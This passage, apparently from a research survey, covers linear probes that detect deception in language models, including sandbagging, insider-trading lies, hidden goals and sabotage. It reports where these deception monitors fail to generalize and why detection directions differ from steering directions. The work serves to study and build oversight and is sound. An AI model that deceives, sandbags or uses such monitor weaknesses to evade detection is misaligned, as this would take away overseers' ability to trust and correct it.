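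Probes trained on one kind of deception often fail on another even when their training activations contain directions that would work on both. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B. The probe's AUROC was 0.874 on one insider-trading test, 0.706 on another and 0.606 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

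They then restricted the probe to a few principal components of the role-playing activations. They used labeled target examples to choose the components, but still trained the weights only on role-playing. With 8 to 15 components, the AUROC rose to 0.929 on the harder insider-trading test and 0.832 on sandbagging. The original probe had given too much weight to directions specific to role-playing.

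Choosing the components with the highest variance worked poorly on these two harder tests. A language model chose better components by reading examples with extreme values on each one and judging whether the contrast would apply to other situations. This method used no target examples and raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

Mahadik and Skapars tried another way to remove irrelevant directions. They prompted a model to play honest and deceptive characters, found the main directions in which the characters' activations differed, and trained probes on activations projected onto those directions. These probes transferred better between most pairs of datasets, although some did worse on the data they were trained on.

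Broader training data can also help, as the results with all domains combined suggest. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes on a very diverse collection of falsehoods and reports that they detected sabotage and deception that the model didn't put into words. The tests included long records of agents at work and models lying about a hidden goal. Earlier comparisons of probes with text-only monitors had mixed results, and one found probes ineffective against hidden goals.

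### Transfer in one direction only

Plain cosine is symmetric, but how well a probe transfers between two settings often depends on which one it was trained on. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared Llama-3.1-70B in a setting where the prompt told the model to deceive and one where the scenario only gave it a reason to. For each setting, Luikham computed the difference between average deceptive and average honest activations over the response. The cosine between the two differences was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, far above the 0.01 expected by chance.

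Probes trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception, while probes trained on instructed deception had an AUROC of at most 0.918 on spontaneous deception. The gap was much larger when the probes had to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty. Probes trained in the spontaneous setting correctly classified every instructed fabrication, but those trained in the instructed setting correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous ones. A safety monitor would need the weaker transfer, from instructed to spontaneous deception, because most deception that matters in practice is spontaneous.

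Mahalanobis cosine similarity can differ between the two directions of transfer because both the reference probe and the covariance come from the target domain. Luikham reports only plain cosines, so we don't know whether Mahalanobis cosine similarity would have predicted this asymmetry.

### Good detectors can be poor steering vectors

A probe may detect a property by using directions that cancel noise, and adding those directions to an activation can change something unrelated to the property. Suppose an activation's first coordinate is the text's length, plus 1 if the answer is true, and its second coordinate is one-tenth of the length. Length is unrelated to truth. Subtracting ten times the second coordinate from the first removes the length and leaves 1 for true answers and 0 for false ones, so the weights (1, −10) detect truth perfectly.

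The average true and false activations differ by (1, 0). The cosine between this difference and the perfect probe is 0.10, so adding the probe's weights to an activation would mostly change the coordinate for length.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* found a similar gap in trained models. Multiplying a probe's weights by the covariance gives its activation pattern, the direction in which activations change as the probe's score rises. The pattern was almost identical to the difference of means, with a median cosine of 0.99. The median cosine between the weights and the pattern was only 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes the trade-off mathematically. A probe maximizes how well a direction predicts the label, while the difference of means maximizes that quantity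 multiplied by the variance along the direction.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between the two:

(V + λI)⁻¹δ

Here I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that fully accounts for the covariance, and a very large λ gives the difference of means. They used each direction to detect and steer truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. To compare steering fairly, they chose strengths that caused the same average KL divergence on unrelated sentences.

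In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property, the best steering direction was closer than the best probe to the difference of means. For sentiment, a direction between the probe and the difference of means steered 27–56% more strongly than the difference of means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used matching texts for detection and steering. Unlike steering with the pullback Fisher metric, none of these directions takes account of how sensitive the model's output is to each change.

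Ying and colleagues found that shared truth directions, which detect falsehoods in many domains, steer the model poorly. They added truth directions to Llama-3.1-8B's activations and measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer on 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one domain increased this difference by 0.05 on average, while the shared direction reduced it by 0.07. The shared direction made both answers more likely, but it raised the wrong answer's log-probability more.

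These effects are small, since an increase of 0.05 raises the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The test also favored domain-specific directions, because it contained only factual questions and many of those directions came from factual data. The sycophancy-specific direction did more harm than the shared one. The experiment is good evidence that a direction can work for detection across many domains without being useful for steering, but it is weak evidence that models never use a shared representation of truth.

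The difference of means can also fail when used for steering. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real and invented places, people and events. The difference of means separated the real from the invented perfectly, but steering with it made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. A second direction, built from the unembedding rows of words that typically begin cautious or confident answers, separated them almost perfectly, and steering with it reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40%. The cosine between the two directions was only 0.11.

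The best token position for detecting deception can also differ from the best one for steering it. In Luikham's study, probes for spontaneous deception did little better than chance at the last token of the prompt (AUROC 0.604), but directions taken from that token steered best. The direction from instructed deception raised the fabrication score on spontaneous prompts from 6 to 85 out of 100, and the one from spontaneous deception raised it to 46. At a slightly later layer, the cosine similarity between these two directions was only 0.05.

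Detection and steering may also transfer differently between models. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit linear maps between the activations of their three models. A probe kept 81–91% of its above-chance performance when moved to another model. The difference of means kept a smaller share of its steering effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive under the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

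Galeone and colleagues also found that the cosine between a detecting direction and a steering direction didn't predict which behaviors are steerable. When they built the two directions separately, the cosine was close to chance both for behaviors they could steer and for those they couldn't. Testing whether a detector's direction can change a behavior therefore requires adding it to the activations and measuring what the model does.
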